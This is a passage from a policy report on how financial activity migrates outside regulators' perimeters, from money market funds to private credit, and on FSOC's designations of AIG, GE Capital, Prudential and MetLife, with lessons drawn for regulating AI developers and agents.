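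In other cases, the right rules exist and bind capable parties, but no single authority can enforce them across the whole task. The misread number caused harm in medicine, investment, insurance and employment. Someone handling an insurance complaint would see only a canceled policy, and a doctor would see only a patient who had stopped her tablets. The ICO comes closest to authority over the whole case because every step used the same false health data. It could investigate the developer, but it could not judge whether stopping metformin was dangerous or restore the insurance policy.

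Within a single sector, a regulator can look for harm that no individual firm would notice. The Bank of England is running simulations to see whether AI agents might "herd", meaning trade the same way at the same time (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It can do this because it already watches the markets where the agents would trade. But no British regulator has the job of connecting harms across pharmacies, banks, insurers and employers.

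## How activity has moved away from financial regulators

The tendency of business to move outside a regulator's perimeter is usually called the boundary problem, a name that comes from Charles Goodhart, a former Bank of England economist. *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) argues that when regulation "actually bites", it penalizes the firms it covers relative to those just outside, so business moves to the firms outside.

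Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose shareholders want a 12% return, while depositors and other lenders accept 4%. A bank that funds 10% of a loan with capital pays an average of 4.8% a year for its money. If the regulator raises the requirement to 15%, the average rises to 5.2%, which adds £4,000 a year to the cost of a £1 million loan. A competitor outside the rules can keep its capital at 10% and charge borrowers less than the bank does. Some economists expect shareholders to accept a lower return from a safer bank, which would make the cost difference smaller.

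A rule drives firms out of the regulated sector only if it costs them money, and one that forces them to give up profitable risks gives them a strong reason to leave. Goodhart applied this to the proposal he made with Avinash Persaud for capital requirements that change over time. He expected people to complain that any regulatory boundary makes competition unequal and borrowing more expensive, and he thought they would be partly right.

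### Deposit rates and money market funds

Customers can leave a regulated product for a substitute that does nearly the same job. In 1933 the US Congress restricted the interest that banks could pay, partly to keep them from taking bigger risks to afford higher rates. The Federal Reserve's cap on savings rates mattered little while market rates stayed low. By 1981 inflation had pushed the rate on three-month Treasury bills to about 14%, but banks could pay only 5.25% on ordinary savings accounts. On savings of $5,000, the difference was more than $430 a year.

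Small savers could not easily buy Treasury bills, because the government sold them in minimum amounts of $10,000. A money market fund pooled their savings, bought bills and other short-term debt, and passed on the interest after fees. Customers could withdraw at short notice, and many could write checks, so the fund worked much like a bank account. Legally, though, customers owned shares in an investment fund, which the securities regulator oversaw. The fund had no interest cap, no deposit insurance and no bank capital requirement. According to the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade body, the funds' assets grew from under $4 billion at the end of 1977 to about $220 billion five years later.

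Congress responded by voting in 1980 to phase out the caps on deposit interest rates, and in 1982 it let banks offer an account that could compete with money market funds. The funds' assets fell to about $180 billion in 1983, but the funds survived and later grew much larger. In September 2008, one of them could not repay its investors in full because it held debt of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the Treasury temporarily guaranteed them, which exposed taxpayers to losses on savings that had left the insured banking system.

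Small savers in China later made a similar move through a phone app. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) describes Yu'ebao, a money market fund that customers of the online retailer Alibaba could invest in through its payment service. The fund paid more than bank deposits and accepted as little as 0.1 yuan.

### Bank-sponsored conduits

A bank can also keep a business but transfer its legal ownership to a separate entity. Before 2007 many large banks set up such entities, called conduits, to buy mortgage securities and other long-term assets. A conduit paid for these assets by selling commercial paper, which is debt that usually falls due within weeks. It had to keep selling new paper to repay the old, so the sponsoring bank promised to step in if buyers disappeared.

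That promise left much of the risk with the bank, but the rules required little capital against it. If a bank held $10 billion of ordinary business loans itself, the international minimum of 8% required $800 million of capital. If a conduit held the loans and the bank gave the right kind of short-term guarantee, the bank needed at most about a tenth as much, even if the same staff had chosen the same loans.

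*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that banks had used conduits to hold $1.3 trillion of assets outside the calculation of their capital requirements. Banks with less capital made more use of the guarantees that reduced their capital requirements, which is good evidence that regulation was an important motive. Buyers of the conduits' commercial paper began to withdraw in August 2007, and most of the losses fell on the sponsoring banks, not on outside investors.

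### AIG and its supervisor

A large group may also have some choice over who supervises it. American International Group (AIG) was an insurance company with about $1 trillion in assets. State regulators supervised each of its American insurers separately. Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, the group as a whole came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that specialized in savings institutions. The OTS got its funding from fees paid by the institutions it oversaw, so it had a reason to make its supervision attractive to them.

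AIG's riskiest business was in its subsidiary AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or other debt defaults. These contracts resemble insurance, but state regulators generally did not treat them as insurance, so sellers did not have to hold the reserves required of insurers. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 also kept most privately negotiated swaps outside the authority of the federal futures and securities regulators. That left the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had little experience with such contracts, as the main authority able to monitor the subsidiary.

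By the end of 2007 AIG had sold swaps that protected buyers against losses on almost $80 billion of complex securities, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. The contracts required AIG to provide cash collateral when the securities lost value or when rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. Both happened, and on September 16, 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the company $85 billion. An official from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) later told Congress that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps by December 2005.

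The AIG case is weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance than the conduits are. AIG may have had ordinary business reasons to own a savings bank, and its state-supervised insurers also lost heavily by investing the cash they received for lending out securities. It more clearly shows that a group can formally have a supervisor while nobody competent oversees its most dangerous activity. In 2010 Congress abolished the OTS and put most swaps under the futures and securities regulators. The same law created FSOC, which later designated AIG for stricter supervision.

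### British capital rules and foreign branches

Episodes like these show how business can leave, but inflation, technology and house prices were also changing, so it is hard to tell how much leaves when a regulator tightens a rule by a given amount. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) could estimate this in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* because Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate capital requirement for each bank. Between 1998 and 2007, these requirements ranged from 8% to 23% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and averaged 10.8%. The data include 132 changes to the requirements.

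The regulator based these requirements mostly on a bank's organization, systems and reporting, not on its loan growth, so a change in the requirement was unlikely to be a reaction to that growth. Aiyar and colleagues also checked whether bad loans could explain both the higher requirements and the lower lending, and found that changes in banks' write-offs did not predict changes in requirements.

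Their sample included 104 regulated banks. Of these, 48 were British-owned and 56 were subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies and so had to meet the British requirements. The sample also included 173 branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of its parent, so it followed the capital rules of the parent's home country, typically a flat 8%. A British company could therefore borrow in London from a lender that the British regulator's capital rules did not cover.

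Aiyar and colleagues measured lending to businesses outside finance. To separate the supply of loans from demand for them, they estimated the demand each bank faced from employment growth in 14 sectors, weighted by how much the bank lent to each sector. When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its loan growth fell by a cumulative 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks seem to have met the higher requirement by lending less, as the amount of capital they held did not change significantly.

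The foreign branches increased their lending instead. The researchers compared each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries, and looked only at changes in those banks' lending that capital requirements could explain. On average, a 1% cut in lending by the regulated banks led to a 3% increase by the branches. The branches' total lending was much smaller, so this increase did not replace three times the lending that was lost. The table shows the calculation.

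| | Regulated banks | Foreign branches |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 104 | 173 |
| Average lending | £9.5 billion | £630 million |
| Total lending | £988 billion | £109 billion |
| Change | down 1% | up 3% |
| Change in money | down £9.9 billion | up £3.3 billion |

The branches therefore replaced about a third of the lost lending. That share depends as much on the size of the outside sector as on how strongly it responds. If the branches had lent twice as much in total and responded in the same proportion, they would have replaced about two thirds. A regulator who assumed that the leakage would stay at one third could badly underestimate it once the outside sector had grown.

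Aiyar and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound, because it excludes loans made from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds. They also acknowledge that a bank may cut its lending more when only its own requirement rises, which puts it at a disadvantage to its regulated competitors, than when every bank's requirement rises. Britain had no recession during those years, so the study cannot show what would happen in one.

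Some of the movement may have happened within banking groups. In preliminary work, the researchers found that groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain shifted loans to the branch when the subsidiary's requirement rose. This shift was larger than the one between unrelated lenders, which makes sense because a group can move a loan without losing the customer.

### American mortgages

The lenders in the British study differed mainly in who regulated them. In the US mortgage market, nonbank lenders had a newer product as well as lighter regulation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that the nonbanks' share of new conforming mortgages rose from around 25% in 2008 to almost 60% in 2017. Conforming mortgages meet the standards for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies.

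In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues estimated how much of this growth was caused by regulation by comparing counties where banks faced different amounts of pressure. Some counties relied on banks that had to rebuild their capital after the financial crisis, or that faced a new capital rule penalizing them for holding mortgage servicing rights. In others, the local banks had paid large settlements over their conduct before and during the crisis. If regulation was pushing lending out of banks, nonbanks should have gained more in the counties where banks were under more pressure.

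Lawsuits against banks did shift business to nonbanks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Buchak and colleagues compared 3,117 counties and found that nonbanks' market share grew 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in one with no exposure. When they accounted for the big banks' share of the local market, the estimate fell by about two thirds, which implies a difference of roughly 2.3 points. The big banks paid most of the settlements, so it is hard to tell whether they retreated because of the lawsuits or for other reasons that affected big banks.

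To isolate the effect of technology, they compared two kinds of nonbank under the same rules: lenders that handle the whole application online, such as Quicken Loans, and lenders that do not. The online lenders charged 0.10 to 0.12 percentage points more than banks, or about $330 a year on a $300,000 loan, while the other nonbanks charged slightly less than banks. Customers who pay extra for an online lender are presumably paying for convenience rather than being driven out of banks by the cost of regulation.

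The published version of the study, from 2018, uses an economic model that attributes roughly 60% of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. Those shares depend on the model's assumptions, but they make it hard to believe that either cause explains the whole change.

Banks also kept part of the market. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) shows that nonbanks replaced them mainly in loans that are easy to sell. A nonbank has no deposits to pay for a thirty-year loan, so it makes the loan, sells it and uses the money to make another. Jumbo loans, mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, are harder to sell. Banks continued to dominate that market although they faced the same new rules there.

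Nonbanks made about three quarters of the mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with weaker credit. Buchak and colleagues point out that taxpayers guarantee much of this debt. The public therefore still bears risk on loans that more lightly supervised companies now make. However, those loans were only very slightly more likely to default than the banks' loans.

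### Leveraged loans and private credit

In March 2013 the three federal bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. They wanted banks to be especially wary when a company's debt exceeded six times its annual earnings. *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares lending by the most closely supervised banks, other banks and nonbanks before and after the guidance. The most closely supervised banks cut back, but only after the regulators explained in late 2014 what they expected. Nonbanks then took over some of the business.

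Kim, Plosser and Santos found that the nonbanks borrowed more from banks afterward, possibly to fund the additional loans. The banks may therefore have remained indirectly exposed to the same risky companies, which is why the paper's title mentions a revolving door. The paper did not find that the nonbanks had laxer lending standards.

Market totals suggest that the guidance did little to reduce this lending overall. Seru reports that new leveraged loans grew by more than 40% between 2013 and 2017, to a record $1.03 trillion. But nonbank firms such as Jefferies and KKR had only just over a tenth of the market in 2017, so banks still arranged most of the loans. The total might also have grown faster without the guidance. In December 2025 two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance, partly because they thought it had pushed lending outside the regulatory perimeter.

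Leveraged lending is part of a longer shift in how large companies borrow. Seru cites research by Irani and colleagues, who found that nonbanks' share of syndicated loan funding rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014. In a syndicated loan, several lenders finance one borrower. Nonbanks stepped in most where a loan required banks to hold more capital and when banks were short of capital.

More recently, attention has turned to private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, usually mid-sized ones, and keep the loans. The International Monetary Fund put the market at $2.1 trillion in 2023, including money that investors had promised but the funds had not yet lent. One possible explanation for the funds' growth is that they could operate with less capital than banks.

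Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*, show that business development companies, an important group of private lenders, could easily meet banks' capital requirements. These American funds lend to mid-sized firms and must publish their accounts. By the standards regulators apply to banks, the typical fund had a capital ratio of about 36%, several times what a bank needs.

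Regulation still helps to explain their growth, because a bank may need much less capital to lend to a fund than to lend to the fund's customers. Under a 10% capital requirement, a bank that lends $100 million directly to mid-sized companies needs $10 million of capital. If it lends the same amount to a fund whose own investors take the first losses, it may have to count only a fifth of the loan, and so need only $2 million. Lending to the fund may well be safer for the bank, but it also makes the bank dependent on a fund that its supervisor does not examine.

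### The size of nonbank finance

The Financial Stability Board's most recent annual survey, published in December 2025, is the broadest count of finance outside banks. It put the assets of nonbank financial firms at about $257 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Nonbank assets grew 9.4% that year, about twice as fast as bank assets.

Most of the money in these figures was never in a bank, so they are weak evidence that finance is escaping regulation, although they are often used that way. The total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, which have their own regulators. It also rises when stock prices do, even if no business moves out of banks. The Board publishes a narrower measure, less than a third of the total, of nonbank activities that could create bank-like dangers, such as a sudden rush to withdraw money.

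Figures for particular lending markets are more informative. Seru looked at six American markets, including mortgages, student loans and small business loans, with $12 trillion of loans outstanding in 2015. He found that nonbanks accounted for around 40%. But a market share does not show why the business moved. Researchers can establish that only by comparing lenders or places whose rules changed with others whose rules did not, as the British and mortgage studies did.

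### Movement that helps, and business that came back

Banks had neglected some of the business that nonbanks took. A $100,000 loan is too small to interest many large banks and too big to be an ordinary personal loan. Seru describes how the online lender Kabbage served borrowers who wanted loans of this size by looking at their sales, shipping costs and online reviews as well as their credit scores. A count of nonbank loans would include these loans, many of which no bank would have made.

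Banks that lose one kind of business can also put their money to better use. Li, Lu and Zheng (2024) studied regulatory changes that made mortgage lending cheaper for nonbanks, and compared counties by how much nonbanks expanded. Where nonbanks expanded more, banks lost mortgage share, but total mortgage lending did not change. Banks with a range of businesses then lent more to small firms there, at lower rates, and more small firms opened.

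Other cases are mixed. The online lender SoFi refinanced the student loans of graduates with good incomes at lower rates than the government, which charged the same rate regardless of risk. Seru notes that bank rules discouraged banks from picking out such customers. The graduates saved money, but the government was presumably left with a larger share of borrowers who might not repay.

Regulators and legislators have also brought business back. New accounting rules made American banks include in their capital calculations loans they had packaged into securities and moved off their books. According to Seru, banks took back more than $600 billion of assets in 2011, mostly credit card and similar consumer debt. Some of the affected banks then tightened their lending. Research by Tang, which Seru summarizes, found that in the places most affected, applications to lenders that match borrowers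 with investors online rose by 25% and the amount people asked for rose by 39%.

Those percentages sound large because online lending started from almost nothing. The increase was $1,108 per thousand inhabitants, or just over a dollar a person. Online lending could have offset only a very small part of a $600 billion change, so most of what the new rules brought back does not seem to have moved out again through it.

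Supervisors usually address lending across borders through agreements with each other. Under the international bank rules known as Basel III, when one country raises a certain capital requirement in a boom, other countries are supposed to apply it to their own banks' lending there. A foreign bank's branch in London would then face the higher British requirement too. Aiyar and colleagues see their results as support for such agreements, but the agreements do not cover lenders that are not banks.

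### What carries over to AI

No comparable measurements exist for AI, but the financial studies give reason to expect that a costly rule for some providers of AI services will send business to others. They also show when this is likely to happen.

A rule drives activity away only if it is burdensome enough to change what firms or customers do. If a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research had to spend $5 million on safety reports, that would equal half a percent of its research budget, and few customers would notice. A rule that delayed each new model by four months, or made an agent stop for approval at every step, would give customers a much stronger reason to look for alternatives.

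For activity to move, the alternative provider must also be able to supply the service. Banks kept the jumbo mortgages because their competitors, which lacked deposits, could not easily fund such loans. Seru adds that European retail banks lost few customers to online competitors, despite heavier regulation after the crisis, partly because the newcomers lacked the data they needed on customers' transactions. In AI, the closest equivalent to those deposits and data would be computing power, a capable model and access to a customer's accounts. If providers outside the rules can get all of these, more activity will move to them.

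Who would gain from the move depends on how far the alternative products, companies or countries are from the rules' reach. The one-third figure from British lending cannot be used to estimate how much would move, because it reflects how large the foreign branches were and how readily companies switched lenders between 1998 and 2007. A pound from a foreign branch is also worth the same to a borrower as a pound from a bank, while two agents that both draft insurance appeals may differ greatly in how often they make mistakes.

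A regulator could start collecting the missing evidence by imposing a duty on some firms before others and recording each firm's customer numbers and types of work before and after. It would also need figures from providers outside the rules, which it may have no power to demand.

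## The designation of nonbank financial firms in the United States

When business moves outside a regulator's authority, a legislature can pass a new law to cover it. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US Congress's main response to the financial crisis, was meant to be a quicker route. Passed in 2010, it lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate individual nonbank financial firms for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which also supervises the largest American banking groups. FSOC designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. None of the four is still designated, and FSOC has added no others.

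### How section 113 works

FSOC has ten voting members, mostly the heads of federal financial regulators, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, or seven votes when every seat is filled. The secretary must be one of those voting in favor, and so can block any designation alone.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the federal judge who struck down MetLife's designation set out the law's two grounds for designating a company (Collyer, 2016). FSOC may do so if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the company's size, connections or mix of activities could pose that threat even without distress. FSOC relied on the distress ground in all four designations.

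Only a financial company is eligible for designation, meaning at least 85% of its revenue or assets must come from or relate to financial activities. Frontier developers fall far short of that, no matter how many banks depend on their models. FSOC's AI working group reported to it in July 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), but FSOC could not use section 113 to put OpenAI or Anthropic under Federal Reserve supervision.

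Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to weigh, including how much the company borrows, how much it relies on short-term debt, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, and how closely another regulator already supervises it. FSOC must also consider any other "risk-related factors" it finds appropriate, a phrase that later mattered in court.

The company has several chances to object. FSOC must send it a proposed decision with reasons, and the company can ask for a hearing before the final vote. In an emergency, FSOC can act first and hear the company afterward. A designated company then has 30 days to sue. The judge may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that normally favors the agency. The judge can only uphold the designation or rescind it. FSOC must also review each designation at least once a year, which gives a company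 that has become safer a regular chance to have its designation removed.

The Federal Reserve, not FSOC, writes the rules for designated companies. Congress told it to set requirements for capital, liquidity (cash and assets that a firm can sell quickly) and risk management, and to limit how much a company can have at stake with any one counterparty. Each company must also have a plan for its own orderly failure. These are largely banking tools, and the Federal Reserve had to work out how to apply them to other businesses. When FSOC designated MetLife, a life insurer, the Federal Reserve had not yet written standards for insurers, so the company did not know how much capital it would have to hold.

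### FSOC's original criteria

FSOC published its first guidance on choosing companies in April 2012. It began with a numerical filter. A nonbank with at least $50 billion in assets went on to closer review if it met any one of five conditions:

- investors held at least $30 billion of credit default swaps that would pay out if the company defaulted;
- it owed at least $3.5 billion on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on prices or events elsewhere;
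- it had at least $20 billion of debt;
- its assets were at least 15 times its shareholders' equity;
- its short-term debt was at least 10% of its assets.

Any company could check itself against these figures, but meeting them triggered only a review. FSOC used public data and information from other regulators to study the companies that met the thresholds. It did not tell a company that it was under consideration until the third and final stage.

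In that stage, FSOC looked for ways one company's trouble could damage the wider economy. The company's lenders and trading partners might lose money. It might have to sell assets so fast that prices fell for everyone holding similar ones. Or it might stop providing a service that customers could not easily get elsewhere.

FSOC grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Size, connections to other firms, and the availability of substitutes were meant to show how much damage a company's distress would do. The other three, borrowing, reliance on short-term funding, and existing supervision, were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to distress, and they later caused trouble for FSOC's lawyers.

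### AIG and Prudential

FSOC designated AIG in July 2013. By then, the swaps that had nearly destroyed the company in 2008 were mostly gone, and AIG had repaid its rescue. FSOC was now concerned about AIG's insurance business, because many customers held policies or annuities that they could cash in early. If a large number did so at once, AIG might have to sell corporate bonds quickly and push down their price.

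AIG did not contest the decision. In 2015 the investor Carl Icahn urged it to split into three companies, partly to escape designation. Management rejected that plan but continued to sell businesses, including a mortgage insurer. FSOC ended the designation in September 2017, over the objections of three members. The majority, which included Janet Yellen, the Obama-appointed chair of the Federal Reserve, cited the company's lower debt, its smaller derivatives business, and a new analysis that made a rush of withdrawals seem less dangerous. That analysis must have mattered a good deal, because AIG's assets had fallen only from about $550 billion to $500 billion since the end of 2012.

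FSOC designated Prudential, a life insurer with about $700 billion in assets, in September 2013 for similar reasons. Prudential was the first company to ask for a hearing. It lost but did not sue. Roy Woodall, FSOC's independent insurance expert, voted against the designation because he thought the scenario behind it contradicted how insurance works. Customers who surrender a policy often pay a penalty and lose cover they may not be able to replace, so they have less reason to run than a bank's depositors do. State regulators can also halt withdrawals.

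When FSOC released Prudential from designation in October 2018, the company's assets had grown to about $830 billion. FSOC cited new work on how quickly policyholders might withdraw and how asset sales would affect markets, and stronger group-wide supervision by New Jersey, the company's home state. Rising markets can increase an insurer's assets without making it more dangerous, but FSOC's assessment of Prudential had still changed much more than the company itself. Jeremy Kress, a law scholar at the University of Michigan and a former Federal Reserve lawyer, called the release "unwise and illegal" in the title of an article that year.

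### How GE Capital shrank

GE Capital was the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric. It leased aircraft, issued store credit cards and lent to mid-sized companies. Much of its money came from bonds and commercial paper, the short-term debt that the bank conduits had also sold before 2007. When those markets froze in 2008, GE Capital needed federal guarantees for its new debt. FSOC designated it on the same day as AIG. Money market funds held GE Capital's paper and many businesses relied on its loans, so a loss of confidence in it could have hurt both.

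General Electric accepted the designation. In April 2015 it announced it would sell most of GE Capital and keep mainly the parts that financed its own industrial products, such as jet engines. The Federal Reserve published its standards for GE Capital that July, after the sales had begun. Wells Fargo bought a large part of the business lending, Goldman Sachs took over the online deposits, and the credit card business became a separate company called Synchrony.

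By early 2016, GE Capital's assets had fallen from about $540 billion to about $265 billion, and its commercial paper from about $43 billion to $5 billion. It no longer owned an American bank or lent to American consumers. FSOC rescinded the company's designation in June 2016, under the same administration that had designated it.

GE Capital's retreat is the best evidence that designation can change a firm. General Electric said publicly that it wanted to shed the label. But it also wanted to please shareholders who valued its manufacturing more than its lending, and GE Capital had already shrunk from more than $600 billion in 2008. Designation probably made the retreat faster and more complete, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause.

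Some of GE Capital's loans went to Wells Fargo and stayed under the Federal Reserve's oversight. Antares, the unit that lent to mid-sized companies owned by private equity firms, went to a Canadian pension fund and became part of the private credit industry. Shrinking GE Capital made it less dangerous to others, but it also moved some of its lending to firms that federal bank supervisors do not examine.

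| Company | Designated | What FSOC feared | Response | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | Early withdrawals by policyholders, forcing asset sales | Did not contest; sold businesses | FSOC rescinded, September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | Loss of short-term funding and a sudden stop in lending | Did not contest; sold over half its assets | FSOC rescinded, June 2016 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | Early withdrawals by policyholders, forcing asset sales | Lost a hearing; did not sue | FSOC rescinded, October 2018 |
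| MetLife | December 2014 | Losses for its creditors, and forced asset sales | Sued | Court rescinded, March 2016 |

### MetLife in court

MetLife, with about $900 billion in assets, was the largest American life insurer and the only company to challenge its designation in court. FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was in the final stage of review. Over the next 14 months, officials met the company's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. After a hearing in November 2014, FSOC voted 9–1 for designation, with Woodall again dissenting.

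The final stage took 17 months. If the length of task that the best AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's longer tests suggest, it would grow more than twentyfold during one such review.

MetLife first argued that it was not eligible for designation, because more than 30% of its assets were abroad and foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity. Collyer rejected this. MetLife had described its foreign subsidiaries as financial when it wanted a benefit from the Federal Reserve in 2000. But she rescinded the designation on other grounds on March 30, 2016, in a decision that became public a week later.

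Collyer's first objection was that FSOC had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into distress. In its 2012 guidance, FSOC had said that three of its six categories would help it assess a company's vulnerability. In the MetLife decision, it used all six to assess only what would happen once the company was already in trouble. An agency can change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed. Collyer held that this was plainly wrong. She based her objection on FSOC's own guidance and did not hold that the Dodd-Frank Act itself requires an estimate of likelihood, so FSOC could have avoided the problem by amending the guidance first.

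She also found that FSOC had assumed losses without estimating them. For example, it noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and "could sustain losses", but did not work out how large the losses might be or which firms would be in trouble as a result. It also did not subtract the collateral that protected some of MetLife's creditors. If a lender was owed $100 million and held $80 million of bonds as security, FSOC would have counted the full $100 million, even though only $20 million was at risk if the bonds kept their value.

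MetLife wanted FSOC to deduct $48.7 billion for collateral of this kind. FSOC answered that creditors who seized the bonds would sell them, which could drive down prices and hurt other holders. That concern is reasonable, but falling bond prices are a different danger from an unpaid debt. FSOC had measured neither, and Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

The third objection was that FSOC had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife. In 2015 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about power plants, that an agency told to regulate when "appropriate and necessary" must consider cost. The Dodd-Frank Act also tells FSOC to consider "appropriate" factors, but only "risk-related" ones. Collyer reasoned that cost can be related to risk because billions of dollars in costs might make an insurer more likely to fail, an argument FSOC had never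 answered.

### Criticism of the ruling

The part about likelihood is a sound reading of FSOC's guidance, but it would be a poor rule for designation in general. A company whose failure would be disastrous often looks safe until shortly before it fails. AIG still had high credit ratings in the summer of 2008. A regulator that had to show distress was likely would usually have to wait until designation was too late to help, and announcing the decision might frighten creditors into withdrawing their funding.

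The reasoning on cost is the easiest to dispute. Congress required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in the same law but not in section 113, and earlier rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington had not required agencies to do one unless Congress asked for it. Collyer doubted that those rulings had survived the Supreme Court's decision. FSOC also could hardly calculate the cost of standards that the Federal Reserve had not written. It could have estimated a range, but it chose to treat cost as irrelevant.

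The judge's argument about the size of the losses was stronger than FSOC's. Supervisors routinely test banks against hypothetical recessions, even though nobody can forecast a panic precisely. FSOC could have done something similar for MetLife by assuming, for example, that a tenth or a quarter of eligible policyholders cashed in their policies within a month, and estimating how much that would move bond prices.

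The government appealed, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) had reported it would. The appeals court heard the case in October 2016 but had not decided it when the Trump administration took office and reconsidered the government's position. In January 2018 both sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. As a result, no higher court has ruled on Collyer's reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

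A law that let regulators designate AI developers would raise the same three questions: whether the regulator must show that a failure is likely, how precisely it must estimate the damage, and whether it must weigh the cost to the developer. The regulator would also have less evidence to work with. Insurers have failed before, so a regulator can study how quickly their customers left and what their creditors lost. No comparable record exists for a flaw in a model that hospitals, banks and government agencies all use. The legislature could avoid years of litigation by answering the three questions in the law itself.

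### Guidance from 2019 to 2026

FSOC can make section 113 easier or harder to use by rewriting its guidance, without a change in the law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) observes that the guidance has changed with presidential administrations.

Under the first Trump administration's guidance, adopted in December 2019, FSOC would first look for risky activities, meaning products or practices, across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, which it expected to be rare. It would also have to assess how likely the company was to get into distress and find that the expected benefits of designation justified the costs. This gave companies more than MetLife had won in court, because FSOC promised all of it voluntarily and in advance.

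In November 2023, under President Biden, FSOC removed all three commitments so that it could choose whichever tool suited a particular risk. FSOC also put its methods for assessing risk into a separate document, which it could depart from without first asking for public comment.

On March 25, 2026, FSOC proposed to bring back most of the 2019 approach. It voted unanimously for opposite approaches in 2023 and 2026 because most of its members had been replaced in between. The table compares the four versions.

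| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | Individual companies | Activities | Whichever suits the risk | Activities |
| Likelihood of distress | Disputed in the MetLife case | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed |
| Costs against benefits | Not required | Required | Not required | Required |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | "Substantially" impairs the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

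FSOC's proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would have FSOC consider the likelihood of distress without having to conclude that distress was reasonably likely, because financial failures are hard to predict. FSOC would examine what could cause distress and use the answer to judge how much good a designation would do. This approach avoids the worst consequence of a likelihood test, although it would still give a company's lawyers another analysis to challenge.

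FSOC would also begin to consider obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as a possible source of financial instability. Each cost-benefit analysis would now have to cover growth and "economic security" as well as the company's own expenses.

The most important addition is a chance for a company to avoid designation. After a preliminary review, FSOC would tell the company and its regulators how they could address the danger, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. It would proceed to a full review only if they failed to address it.

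Suppose a private credit fund grew so large that a rush of withdrawals could disrupt lending to thousands of companies. FSOC would first study the practice across the industry and raise it with the securities regulator. It could write to that agency, wait for a plan and, if necessary, issue a public recommendation, which the agency could ignore. FSOC would turn to the fund itself only after that, with a preliminary review, up to six months for the fund to make changes, an in-depth review, a cost-benefit analysis, a proposed decision, a hearing and a final vote. The law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes this process as a longer and narrower path to designation.

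Each step is defensible on its own. It makes sense to ask the securities regulator before bringing in a new supervisor, and a fund that fixes the problem in six months gives the public what it needs at little cost. But a fund can lose its investors in a week, and the steps together could easily take longer than the 17 months that MetLife's final review took.

FSOC had not adopted the proposal by July 15, 2026, when it discussed the public comments and said it would keep working toward a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes at the September 29 meeting only on the council's budget and the previous meeting's minutes. FSOC appears not to have adopted a final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance still applies, at least formally.

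A bill in Congress, the FSOC Improvement Act, would require FSOC to consider alternatives before it designates a company. A future council could not undo that requirement by rewriting its guidance. The investment fund industry supports both the bill and the proposal, according to ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). ICI's members include some of the firms that FSOC would be most likely to consider for designation.

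### The case against designation

Several FSOC members now doubt that it should have the power to designate nonbank firms. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* quotes Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), calling nonbank designation "ill-advised and flawed from the start". Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that predicting the effects of distress at such varied companies is extremely difficult, so designation means "picking winners and losers".

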